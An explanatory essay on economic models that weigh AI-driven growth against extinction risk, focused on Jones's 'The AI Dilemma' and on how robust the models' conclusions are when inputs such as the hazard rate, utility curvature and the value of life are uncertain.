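# Robust conclusions and point estimates in models of AI growth and catastrophic risk

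## What do these models calculate, and which inputs are unknown?

Growth–risk models are a small family of economic models that weigh the prosperity AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. An economist assumes how fast AI would make people richer, how likely it is to cause extinction, and how much a rich society gains from getting richer still, then calculates which policy gives the highest expected welfare. The results can look like advice to a government on how many years to run the technology or what share of GDP to spend on safety. But nobody knows the inputs with any precision, so even people who take the models seriously disagree about whether to trust the numbers or only the direction in which each input moves them.

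In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones considers an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year for as long as people run it, with a fixed chance of extinction each year. Utility is assumed to be logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption ends up 55 times higher if humanity survives, but the total chance of extinction over those years is about one in three. If the yearly chance is 2%, the best policy is to shut the AI down immediately. Jones calls both percentages "completely made up", but thinks the real range of uncertainty surely includes both.

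### What the models have in common

Each model has a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses whatever gives the highest expected welfare. The planner is a device for working out what would be best, and implies no forecast of what governments or AI companies will do. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)* (the slang term for the probability that AI ends in human extinction), write the planner's goal in a form that, with small changes, covers Jones's models too:

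W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c(t)) · M(t) dt

The formula multiplies the value u of consumption c at each future date by the probability M that humanity is still alive then, discounts the result at the rate ρ because it lies in the future, and adds up the results over all dates.

The survival probability M depends on the hazard rate (δ), the chance of extinction per year given survival so far. Hazards add up over time, and the probability of surviving a total hazard of X is e^(−X). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which totals 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Jones's one-in-three chance of extinction is calculated the same way, since forty years at 1% a year total 0.4 and e^(−0.4) is about 0.67. Other models, including a second one in Jones's paper, instead use a one-time risk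 (P), the probability that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. If they survive that moment, the danger is over.

The effective discount rate (D) is ρ plus the mortality rate minus the birth rate. In Jones's second model, D is 2% a year without AI, so a constant stream of welfare is worth 1/D, or 50, years of its current flow. If D were 1%, the same stream would be worth 100 years, so a planner with a lower D has more to lose from extinction.

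### Utility and the value of life

That leaves u(c), the value of a year lived at consumption c. Nearly all of this literature uses CRRA utility (for "constant relative risk aversion"), a standard formula in which one number, γ, fixes the curvature at every level of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Curvature, γ, is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar to them falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, on a scale where death is zero.

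When γ exceeds 1, the second term of the formula is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Economists call such utility bounded. When γ equals 1, utility has no upper limit.

To fix ū, Jones uses the value of life (v), which is what a year of life is worth measured in years of consumption:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. The usual American figure for a statistical life is about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, against consumption of about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. Set today's consumption to 1, require v to equal 6, and ū has to be 6 under logarithmic utility and 7 when γ is 2. The two cases then look like this:

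| Consumption, relative to today | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.0 |

Now offer the planner a bet: consumption rises tenfold at once and for good, but with probability P everyone dies. The bet is worth taking if (1 − P) times the new utility is more than 6. Under logarithmic utility that holds for any P below about 28%, and with γ at 2 for any P below about 13%. These are risk cutoffs (P*), the largest one-time risk the planner accepts. Raise the prize from tenfold to infinite consumption, and the cutoff with γ at 2 creeps up to 14%, while the logarithmic planner accepts any risk short of certain death. (Jones's own cutoffs are lower than these where γ is above 1, mainly because in that model the economy keeps growing without AI.)

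The value of life also explains why the recommendation flips between a hazard of 1% and 2%. In Jones's first model, the planner should keep running the AI until v rises to g/δ, the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. At a hazard of 1%, that ratio is 10, so the planner continues until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which under logarithmic utility requires the 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2%, the ratio is 5, and a year of life is already worth 6, so the stopping point has passed. The recommendation switches at δ = g/v, which is about 1.67% a year with these inputs. This is a break-even condition, a combination of inputs at which the recommended action changes, and it helps show how much each unknown matters.

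### The unknown inputs

Extinction risk is the most obvious unknown input. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on. Growiec and Prettner call putting a figure on it "a daunting task" and collect published guesses ranging from under 0.01% to over 95%.

There is no observed frequency of AI-caused extinction, but there are surveys of expert opinion. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. Different groups of respondents got different wordings of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% when the question named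 human inability to control AI systems as the cause. That last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower event should be less likely. Means were much higher than medians, between 14% and 19%.

The answers behind those medians vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The 241 language models in Kauk's study agree far more closely, but Kauk thinks they probably repeat published polls, so they add little evidence. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that only 15% of those contacted took part. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of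 magnitude depending on how the question was worded.

Newer surveys haven't narrowed the range of estimates much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Catastrophe" there means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is less severe than extinction. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were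 also the least concerned.

The surveys give a total probability, but Jones's first model uses a yearly hazard. Even a perfectly reliable survey answer could therefore support either recommendation, depending on how the risk is assumed to be spread over time. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over a century, the hazard is 0.05% a year, far below the break-even 1.67%. If it is concentrated in three years, the hazard is 1.7% a year, just above break-even.

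Growth under AI is nearly as uncertain. Jones deliberately chose 10% a year to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year. Economists forecast 3.5% if AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a scenario they gave a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Using 3.5% instead of 10% in Jones's rule lowers the break-even hazard from 1.67% to under 0.6%. Published estimates range even more widely, from a few hundredths of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable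 AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. If so, further progress in AI won't settle that disagreement by itself.

Curvature, γ, is hard to estimate, partly because it describes two things at once. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time, explains that γ measures both how strongly people dislike gambling with their resources and how quickly extra consumption loses value as they grow richer over time. People's attitudes to bets and to saving need not imply the same γ. No society has ever lived at 55 times present American consumption, so the formula is pure extrapolation at that end of the table. The value of life, v, is less uncertain, but it still affects the result. If v were 9 instead of 6, the break-even hazard would be 1.1%.

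Discounting is a different sort of unknown because it is partly an ethical question. We can infer from data on saving how people weigh their own futures, but not how much weight people not yet born deserve. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives future generations no weight in the baseline and remarks that choosing any particular weight raises "complicated philosophical issues".

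There is almost no evidence on how much safety work reduces risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out safety spending. The 2025 paper includes it, but has to let the share of the risk that spending could remove range from 0% to 100%. It also lets the fraction of that share eliminated by spending a full year's GDP range from 0% to 99%.

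### Wrong numbers and wrong formulas

All of that is uncertainty about parameters, meaning nobody is sure which values to put into the formula. Uncertainty about the model is the possibility that the formula itself has the wrong structure, and trying more values for δ or γ will not reveal that error.

The models differ on when extinction can happen. Jones models a one-time risk, so extinction happens at adoption or never. Growiec and Prettner allow for an AI whose goals fit human welfare at first and drift away later, so extinction can happen long after the boom has begun. They also break p(doom) into steps: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over decision-making, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether they go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them. Two of their illustrative scenarios give a p(doom) of about 20%, but transformative AI has an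 even chance of never arriving in one and is certain to arrive in the other. The expected gains from growth are quite different in the two, so a planner who knew only the 20% would not know enough to choose.

Another example is how a model counts deaths. Jones's planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than this implies. To represent their view, the model would have to count deaths differently.

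### What kind of answer to expect

In the conclusion, Jones presents the models as a way to study how the answer changes with the set-up of the problem. Jones says the goal is not an exact answer, because the answer depends on "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify".

On that reading, "run the AI for 40 years" is a point estimate, a single number given as the model's answer, and nobody should plan around it. The fall from 40 years to zero as the hazard rises from 1% to 2% is a comparative static, the change in the answer when one input changes and stated others (here 10% growth, logarithmic utility and a v of 6) stay fixed. A sign result gives only the direction of the change, as in "a higher hazard never justifies running the AI for longer". In Jones's first model, this result holds whatever the true hazard is, so it doesn't depend on the made-up percentages. It is not much help in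 deciding whether to run the AI, though, because that depends on whether the hazard is above or below g/v.

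## What makes a model's conclusion robust?

Economists were deriving directions without magnitudes long before anyone modelled AI. Paul Samuelson made a general method of it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Economists seldom know the exact shape of a cost curve or a demand curve, but they often know which way it slopes, and sometimes that is enough. Suppose someone chooses x to make F(x, a) as large as possible, where a is a circumstance outside their control. When a rises slightly, the best x moves by

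dx/da = F_xa / (−F_xx)

F_xx is the rate at which the gain from extra x changes as x grows. It is negative at a maximum, since otherwise a further increase in x would raise F, so the denominator is positive. F_xa is the effect of a on the gain from extra x. The best x therefore rises if a increases that gain and falls if a reduces it, whatever the sizes of F_xa and F_xx. For example, a tax of a dollars per unit reduces a firm's gain from each extra unit sold by a dollars. F_xa is then −1, so a higher tax never leads the firm to produce more, whatever its costs and its customers' demand.

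### Directions that hold for any utility function

Samuelson's formula needs smooth curves and small changes, but adopting a dangerous technology is a jump. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choice to move in only one direction as a circumstance changes, and it covers jumps too. ("Monotone" means never turning back.) The main part of it is the single-crossing condition. Take a higher option x″ and a lower option x′, and let the circumstance s rise from s′ to s″. Then:

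if f(x″, s′) ≥ f(x′, s′), then f(x″, s″) ≥ f(x′, s″)

and likewise with > in place of ≥. In words, if the higher option is already at least as good as the lower one, raising s can't make it the worse of the two. As s rises, the advantage of the higher option may cross from negative to positive, but never back again.

A robust conclusion about whether to adopt AI can require few assumptions. Let A be the value of the future with AI if humanity survives, N the value of the future without AI, and P the probability that adopting AI causes extinction, which has value zero. Adopting is worth sA, where s = 1 − P is the chance of survival, and not adopting is worth N. Suppose N is positive and the planner adopts when s is 0.90. Then A must also be positive, so raising s to 0.95 makes adopting worth more without changing N, and the planner still adopts. A planner who refuses a 5% risk of extinction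 therefore also refuses a 10% risk.

That proof doesn't depend on the curvature γ, the value of life v or the growth rate. It doesn't even assume that people prefer more consumption to less. It does assume that N is positive, meaning that life without AI is better than extinction. If someone thought life without AI was worse than extinction, and life with AI worse still, a greater chance of extinction would count in favour of adopting AI. In *Comparing Equilibria*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) gave economists a formal way to identify which assumptions are "critical" to a conclusion, as the assumption that N is positive is here.

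The argument extends to choices with many options because it applies to each pair of options. In Jones's first model, a planner who runs the AI for T years survives with probability e^(−δT) and ends up with consumption c_T, so running it for T years is worth e^(−δT) · u(c_T). Under logarithmic utility, running it for 40 years instead of 20 raises utility from 8 to 10, a factor of 1.25. At a hazard of 1% a year, the longer run multiplies the chance of survival by 0.82. Since 1.25 × 0.82 is just above 1, the longer run is better. At 2% the survival factor is 0.67, and the shorter run is better. A different utility function would change the 1.25, but a higher hazard always lowers the survival factor. So the sign result that a higher hazard never justifies running the AI for longer holds for every utility function that ranks survival above extinction.

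A proof can sometimes show that a conclusion doesn't depend on a simplification. Milgrom (1994), in *Comparing Optima*, considers models in which the best choice balances a benefit against a cost. Many conclusions about the direction in which the best choice changes hold for any benefit formula if they hold for a simple one. For example, if a conclusion about how a risk-averse investor responds to some change holds when expected returns follow a straight line, it also holds when they follow any curve. Amir and Rietzke (2025) showed that weaker conditions than Shannon and Milgrom's are enough for comparing only two cases, such as a monopolist's choice and a planner's.

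These proofs don't help when a circumstance affects the outcome through two channels in opposite directions, because the answer then depends on which effect is larger.

### Comparing models

Many policy models are too large for proofs of this kind. In the 1970s, American energy policy drew on big computer models that produced long tables of projections. In *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982) report that many people who studied energy policy thought this preoccupation with detailed numbers had reduced the models' influence on important decisions. All three worked on the Energy Modeling Forum, which Stanford University set up in 1976. By 1982 the forum had started seven studies, on subjects from coal to the world oil market, and in each one the organisers used a much simpler framework to explain the large models' results.

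Jones's remark that the goal is not an exact answer belongs to this tradition. The slogan began as advice on making models useful to policymakers, who can do more with an explanation than with a table of results. But it doesn't show that an insight is more likely to be true than a number from the same model. If the model leaves out something important, it may get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size.

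The population biologist Richard Levins (1966) noted in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. He thought no manageable model could be maximally general, realistic and precise at once, and preferred to give up precision. The modeller then assumes only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and the predictions are inequalities. Even such a model contains artificial assumptions, so Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. He summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result a "robust theorem" if all the models gave a similar one.

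Levins also gives an example of a result that fails. A standard equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r is how fast the species breeds and K is the population its environment can support. If K fluctuates, the equation implies that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. This is because a high r also makes the population fall faster whenever it is above K, even though r was defined as a rate of increase. If the equation also subtracts a steady loss to predators, px, the result can reverse. With K constant, for instance, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger for species that breed faster. Levins concludes that the original claim "cannot be asserted as a biological fact".

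### A ladder of tests

These ideas suggest three tests for a growth–risk model, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The parameter test keeps the model's formulas and changes the inputs, such as the hazard rate, γ or v.
2. The formula test keeps the causal story and changes the mathematics that expresses it, for example by using a different utility function, or a hazard that falls over time where the original had a constant one.
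3. The causal test changes what affects what. It might let safety spending lower the hazard, or let the danger outlast the moment of adoption.

A conclusion has parameter robustness if it passes the parameter test. It has structural robustness if it also still holds when the model's formula and causal structure change.

Jones's best running time of 40 years is not robust to changes in γ. If γ rises from 1 to 2 and the hazard stays at 1%, the best running time drops to about four and a half years. The break-even hazard, g/v, is 1.67% in both cases.

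The adoption result is much more robust. Its proof covers every value of P and every utility function under which N is positive, so the claim that a higher risk never makes a planner more willing to adopt passes the parameter test and, with respect to utility, the formula test. But the proof holds A fixed as P rises, and in reality the two may rise together. If AI is dangerous because it is capable, riskier systems will also make people richer. With the utilities in the earlier table, a planner should refuse an AI that doubles consumption at an 11% risk of extinction and accept one that multiplies consumption by ten at a 12% risk, whether γ is 1 or 2. So the claim that we should be less willing to adopt a riskier AI is correct if everything else is equal, but it can be wrong when we compare actual AI systems.

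Whether a conclusion passes a robustness test also depends on which alternatives someone tried. A result that holds for γ from 1 to 3 but fails at 0.5 is robust only for readers who think 0.5 is implausible. Formulas and causal structures have no such range to search, because nobody can list all the possibilities.

### Different kinds of conclusion

Growth–risk models produce several kinds of conclusion besides point estimates, and they tend to fail in different places.

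| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Sign | A higher hazard never justifies running the AI for longer |
| Ordering | Of two equally risky AIs, the one that makes people richer is the better bet |
| Limit | With γ at 2, no gain in consumption justifies a one-time risk above about 14% |
| Break-even condition | Shut the AI down if the hazard exceeds g/v |
| Share of simulations | Shutting down is best in two thirds of random draws |
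| Worst-case guarantee | Whatever the hazard turns out to be, the policy loses no more than a stated amount |

Signs and orderings are the easiest conclusions to defend because they are the weakest claims, but on their own they are often not enough to decide what to do. A limit is more fragile than it looks, because the 14% depends on utility at infinite consumption, for which there is no data. Break-even conditions contain magnitudes, but readers can substitute their own values.

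A modeller can draw the unknown inputs at random many times and count the share of simulations in which each policy comes out best. That share depends heavily on how the modeller draws the inputs, even though it can look like a measure of the policy's robustness. In Jones's first model, for example, the break-even hazard is 1.67% a year. Suppose we know only that the true hazard is between 0.01% and 5% a year. If every hazard in that range is equally likely, shutting down is best in 67% of draws. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, which is just as natural a way to express ignorance, the share is 18%.

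A worst-case guarantee avoids choosing probabilities, but it covers only the possibilities that the modeller put on the list.

### Is agreement between models evidence?

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins's slogan. They pointed out that agreement among models proves a conclusion only if we know that one of the models is true. Modellers almost never know this. Either they know that all their models are false, or they don't know whether any is true. Perhaps, Orzack and Sober wrote, "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks". If ten growth–risk models agree about the effect of γ, for example, that may be because they all use CRRA utility.

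Levins's reply, *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), splits each model into a common core C and a variable part V, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it may hold in some cases. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with V₁, with V₂, and so on. If the Vs cover every admissible alternative, C implies R by itself. If they cover only some, our confidence that C is responsible for R should grow with the variety of the Vs. This argument is about where R comes from, and belief in C has to come from observation. Levins says observation enters twice, when scientists choose the core and when they test its predictions.

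I think this answers the logical objection, though at the price of a more modest claim than the slogan suggests.

In *Robustness Analysis*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2005) defends that modest claim with an example from ecology. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab). Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is how readily predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. The ratio of predators to prey is therefore rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls, leaving relatively more prey. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

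The same model also implies that both populations cycle forever. If the model includes a limit on how many prey the environment can support, the endless cycles disappear, but the Volterra principle still holds. It also holds if there is a cap on how much each predator can eat. Weisberg states the robust theorem as a conditional: other things being equal, if prey growth mainly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mainly control the number of prey, a general pesticide favours the prey. Comparing models is a way to find such theorems, but our reason to believe that they apply to real animals is what Weisberg calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that equations of this type can represent populations at all. To apply the theorem to a particular lake, an ecologist must still show that the lake has the structure the theorem assumes and that nothing else overrides the effect.

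Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) make a similar case for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable, and Galilean assumptions, which deliberately leave out other causes. Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model, in which industry clusters in one region when transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and firms have strong market power. Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts away like an iceberg. Later economists used linear transport costs instead and changed the utility function, and industry still clustered under the same conditions. But when others added a high cost of shipping farm goods, industry stayed dispersed. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this result reveals a further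 cause and don't think it discredits the original mechanism.

In growth–risk models, the assumption that extra consumption matters less to richer people is substantial, while a constant yearly hazard is mostly a tractability assumption. Leaving out safety spending, as *The A.I. Dilemma* does, is a Galilean assumption. CRRA utility is harder to classify. It includes the substantial assumption that extra consumption loses value, but it also uses a single γ to describe that loss at every level of consumption, which is a convenience. Utility has a ceiling when γ exceeds 1 because of this use of a single γ.

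Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova criticised this defence in 2011. They argued that robustness analysis is "a method of discovery rather than confirmation", because some false assumptions always remain untested and because modellers draw their alternatives from the same set of modelling tools. One of their examples is a theorem that different types of auction raise the same expected revenue. The theorem holds under many changes of assumption, but fails when bidders' valuations depend on one another.

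Replying in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) agree that comparing models is no substitute for data, and that it is worthless unless the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. They reject the demand that every false assumption be removed, because no model could meet it. For two simplifications to count as independent, they require only that modellers have no prior reason to expect both to distort the result in the same way. They also expect competition to help, because economists gain by showing that someone else's result is fragile. But they partly share the worry about common frameworks, and write that no amount of robustness analysis will help if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

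That concession matters more for AI than for industrial geography. The AI literature is small and recent, so researchers have had little time to find where one another's results fail. Most of the models also use the same utility formula and the same type of planner.

### What robustness can establish without data on extinction

The testing of predictions, one of Levins's two points of contact with observation, is almost entirely missing for these models. Economists can still check parts of the core by studying what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, how people save and insure, and how AI affects growth. Weisberg's low-level confirmation is patchy as well. The survival formula e^(−X) is ordinary probability and needs no special evidence from AI. There is some evidence on utility at the incomes people have had, but none at far higher incomes, and there is no evidence that AI risk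 arrives as a constant yearly hazard.

When several growth–risk models produce results in the same direction, we can conclude at most that this direction follows if their shared core assumptions about welfare and risk are roughly right, and that it probably doesn't result from the models' particular simplifications. Adding another model with the same core assumptions doesn't make those assumptions more believable.

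A failed test is easier to interpret because it needs no data on extinction. If the direction reverses in even one plausible model, the conclusion isn't structurally robust. The reversal may also help researchers decide what to measure next. In the example with 11% and 12% risks, the planner's answer depends on how closely danger and economic benefit rise together as AI systems become more capable, and researchers can at least begin to study that with existing systems.

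## Does a more sharply curved utility function always lower the risk worth taking?

Jones's best running time falls sharply as γ rises from 1 to 2. The size of that drop depends on made-up inputs, but the direction might not. Both models in Jones's 2023 working paper are simple enough to check for every value of γ, and in both, more curvature lowers the risk worth taking. This holds only if the value of life v stays the same while γ changes, a condition that is easy to overlook.

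### When to switch the AI off

The planner in the first model chooses T, the number of years to run the AI, to maximize e^(−δT) · u(c), where consumption c starts at 1 and grows at rate g. Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Population and the discount rate then scale the value of every option equally, so they don't affect the choice of T.

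Running the AI longer lowers the chance of survival at a rate of δ a year, but it also raises consumption at rate g. By the definition of v, 1% more consumption adds 1/v percent to utility, so utility grows at rate g/v. The planner keeps the AI running while g/v is greater than δ and stops when the two are equal, which is when v = g/δ.

As people get richer, v rises, so each further year of growth adds a smaller percentage to utility until it no longer makes up for the hazard. With 10% growth and v starting at 6, the results are:

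| γ | Years of use, hazard 1% | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk | Years of use, hazard 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3 are Jones's, and the row for 1.5 comes from the same formula. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 removes 32 years of use, which is most of the total fall, while raising it from 2 to 3 removes only two. A small error in γ therefore matters far more near 1 than at higher values.

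### Why the direction holds for every γ

The table covers only a few values, but there is a short proof for the rest. Write k for γ − 1. Under CRRA utility, v rises as people get richer according to

dv/d(log c) = 1 + kv

Under logarithmic utility, k is 0, so v rises by 1 each time consumption is multiplied by e (about 2.7). If γ is 2 and v starts at 6, v initially rises seven times as fast.

The planner stops when v has climbed from its present level to g/δ. The amount of growth this takes, measured in log consumption, is

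log c* = ∫ ds/(1 + ks), from s = v to s = g/δ

where c* is consumption at the stopping point. Raising k makes 1/(1 + ks) smaller at every positive s, so the whole integral shrinks. With v at 6 and g/δ at 10, it is 4 when γ is 1, log(11/7) or 0.45 when γ is 2, and ½ log(21/13) or 0.24 when γ is 3. Dividing by the growth rate of 0.1 gives the years of use in the table.

This argument holds for any hazard, growth rate or v. If g/δ is already below v, a planner with γ at 1 or above doesn't run the AI at all, and raising γ doesn't change that. So within the first model the curvature result passes the parameter test, as long as "lowers" includes "leaves at zero".

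A higher γ also lowers the risk worth taking when γ is below 1, but the recommendations there become extreme. At a hazard of 1%, a planner with γ at 0.95 runs the AI for 67 years and accepts about a 50% chance of extinction. At 0.9 the planner never stops, because v rises towards 10 but never reaches it. Even at a 2% hazard, the planner never stops if γ is below 0.8. In that case, expected welfare grows without limit the longer the AI runs, even though the chance that humanity survives falls towards zero.

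The model also leaves out growth without AI, so the planner must choose between running the AI and stagnation. This makes running the AI look better than it should, which is one reason to look at the second model.

### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, adopting the AI permanently raises growth from g0 to g1, but with probability P everyone dies at once. The planner cannot run the AI for a while and then stop.

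If AI leaves ordinary mortality unchanged, the model simplifies a great deal. The welfare from consumption that starts at today's level and grows at rate g forever is

(1/D) · (v + G), where G = g/(D + kg)

D is the effective discount rate, v is the value of life at today's consumption, and G is what growth adds to that value, written G0 without AI and G1 with AI. Under logarithmic utility, with D at 2%, growth of 2% adds 1 and growth of 10% adds 5. Since v is 6, the planner is choosing between a future worth 7 for certain and one worth 11 with probability 1 − P, and should take the gamble if P is below 4/11, or 36%. With γ at 2, the same growth rates add 0.50 and 0.83. The choice is then between 6.50 for certain and 6.83 with probability 1 − P, so the gamble is worth taking only if P is below 4.9%.

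In general the cutoff is (G1 − G0)/(v + G1), which written out in full is

P* = D(g1 − g0) / [(D + k·g0)(v(D + k·g1) + g1)]

The numerator does not contain k, and both factors in the denominator rise with k, so a higher γ always means a lower cutoff. (With γ far enough below 1, welfare with AI is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain death.) In the formula, the cutoff is also lower if life is worth more today or if the economy would grow faster without AI.

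| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

For 10% growth, Jones reports 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% as the risk worth taking. The 35% is for γ = 1.01, which approximates logarithmic utility. The simplified formula reproduces all three figures.

These numbers are from the November 2023 working paper, whose tables match those of Jones's September 2023 draft. The second model changed after that. Tom Houlden's summary for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), describes a revised version in which the planner can discount the welfare of future generations at a different rate from the one individuals apply to their own futures. A journal published the article later that year as Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones summarises it in a slide talk, *Artificial Intelligence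 and Economic Growth* (2025), which gives a cutoff of 33% under logarithmic utility and "2% or less" for γ at 2 or 3.

The second figure, 2%, does not fit the 2023 table, where the cutoff for γ = 2 is 4.9%. A different discount rate cannot explain the gap, because if D in the 2023 formula is set so that logarithmic utility gives 33%, the cutoff for γ = 2 is still about 5%. Some other input or part of the set-up must differ. The two versions agree on the direction of the effect, but a reader who needs the number has to know which version it came from, since 2% and 4.9% can lead to opposite decisions.

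### Infinite growth

If AI brought a singularity, meaning immediate infinite consumption, a planner with γ of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this result "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

Above 1, the cutoff has a simple form:

P* = 1/(1 + kv) · 1/(1 + k·g0/D)

The first factor is what the cutoff would be if there were no growth without AI. At γ = 2 it is 1/7, the 14% limit from the earlier example of a tenfold gain in consumption. The second factor lowers the cutoff because ordinary growth would take people part of the way to the ceiling even without AI. With growth and D both at 2%, this factor is 1/2 at γ = 2, so the cutoff is 7.1%. At γ = 3 the two factors are 1/13 and 1/3, so the cutoff is 2.6%. Both factors fall as γ rises, so a higher γ still lowers the cutoff.

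An upper bound on utility makes the planner cautious if it is close to today's utility. Utility at infinite consumption is v + 1/k. With γ at 1.01, that is 106, against 6 today, and the planner still accepts a 93% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the bound is 7, and the planner is cautious because people are already close to the best life the formula allows. This is a strong claim about what the future could offer, and it follows from two numbers estimated at present-day incomes.

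*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones saying in 2024 that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". Whether that is true depends on γ and on what one measures. With γ at 2, growth of 10% gives 98% of the total welfare of a singularity, but only two thirds of its improvement over ordinary growth. The planner weighs this improvement against the risk, so the risk cutoff is still noticeably higher for a singularity (7.1%) than for 10% growth (4.9%). With logarithmic utility, the difference in welfare between the two outcomes is infinite.

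### The value of life has to stay fixed

All of these results compare planners with different values of γ but the same v. To keep v at 6, the constant ū in the utility function must change whenever γ does. If ū stays fixed instead, a higher γ can raise the risk worth taking.

With γ above 1, the value of life is

v(c) = ū·c^k − 1/k

Suppose ū is 20, consumption starts at 0.3, AI growth is 10% and the hazard is 1%. With γ at 2, v starts at 5, and the planner runs the AI for 6.1 years before v reaches 10. With γ at 3, v starts at only 1.3, and the planner runs it for 8.8 years. The total risk worth taking is higher with the more sharply curved utility function, 8.4% rather than 5.9%, because raising γ also makes life much less valuable at the starting point.

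This example is artificial, and the comparison doesn't mean much by itself, because the preferences that a given ū represents depend on the units used to measure consumption. Changing γ while holding ū fixed is therefore not a well-defined experiment until someone picks the units. The value of life, v, doesn't have this problem, since it is a ratio that economists estimate from how people trade money against risk. It is the right thing to hold fixed when asking what follows if our estimate of γ is wrong.

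But people also use the result to compare groups, and then v may well differ. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. Take a country where consumption is half the American level, and suppose its people have the utility function that fits the American v of 6. Their own v is then 5.3 if γ is 1, 2.5 if γ is 2, and 1.1 if γ is 3. At a hazard of 2% a year, the best running time for that country is:

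| γ | Value of life there | Years of use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 11% |

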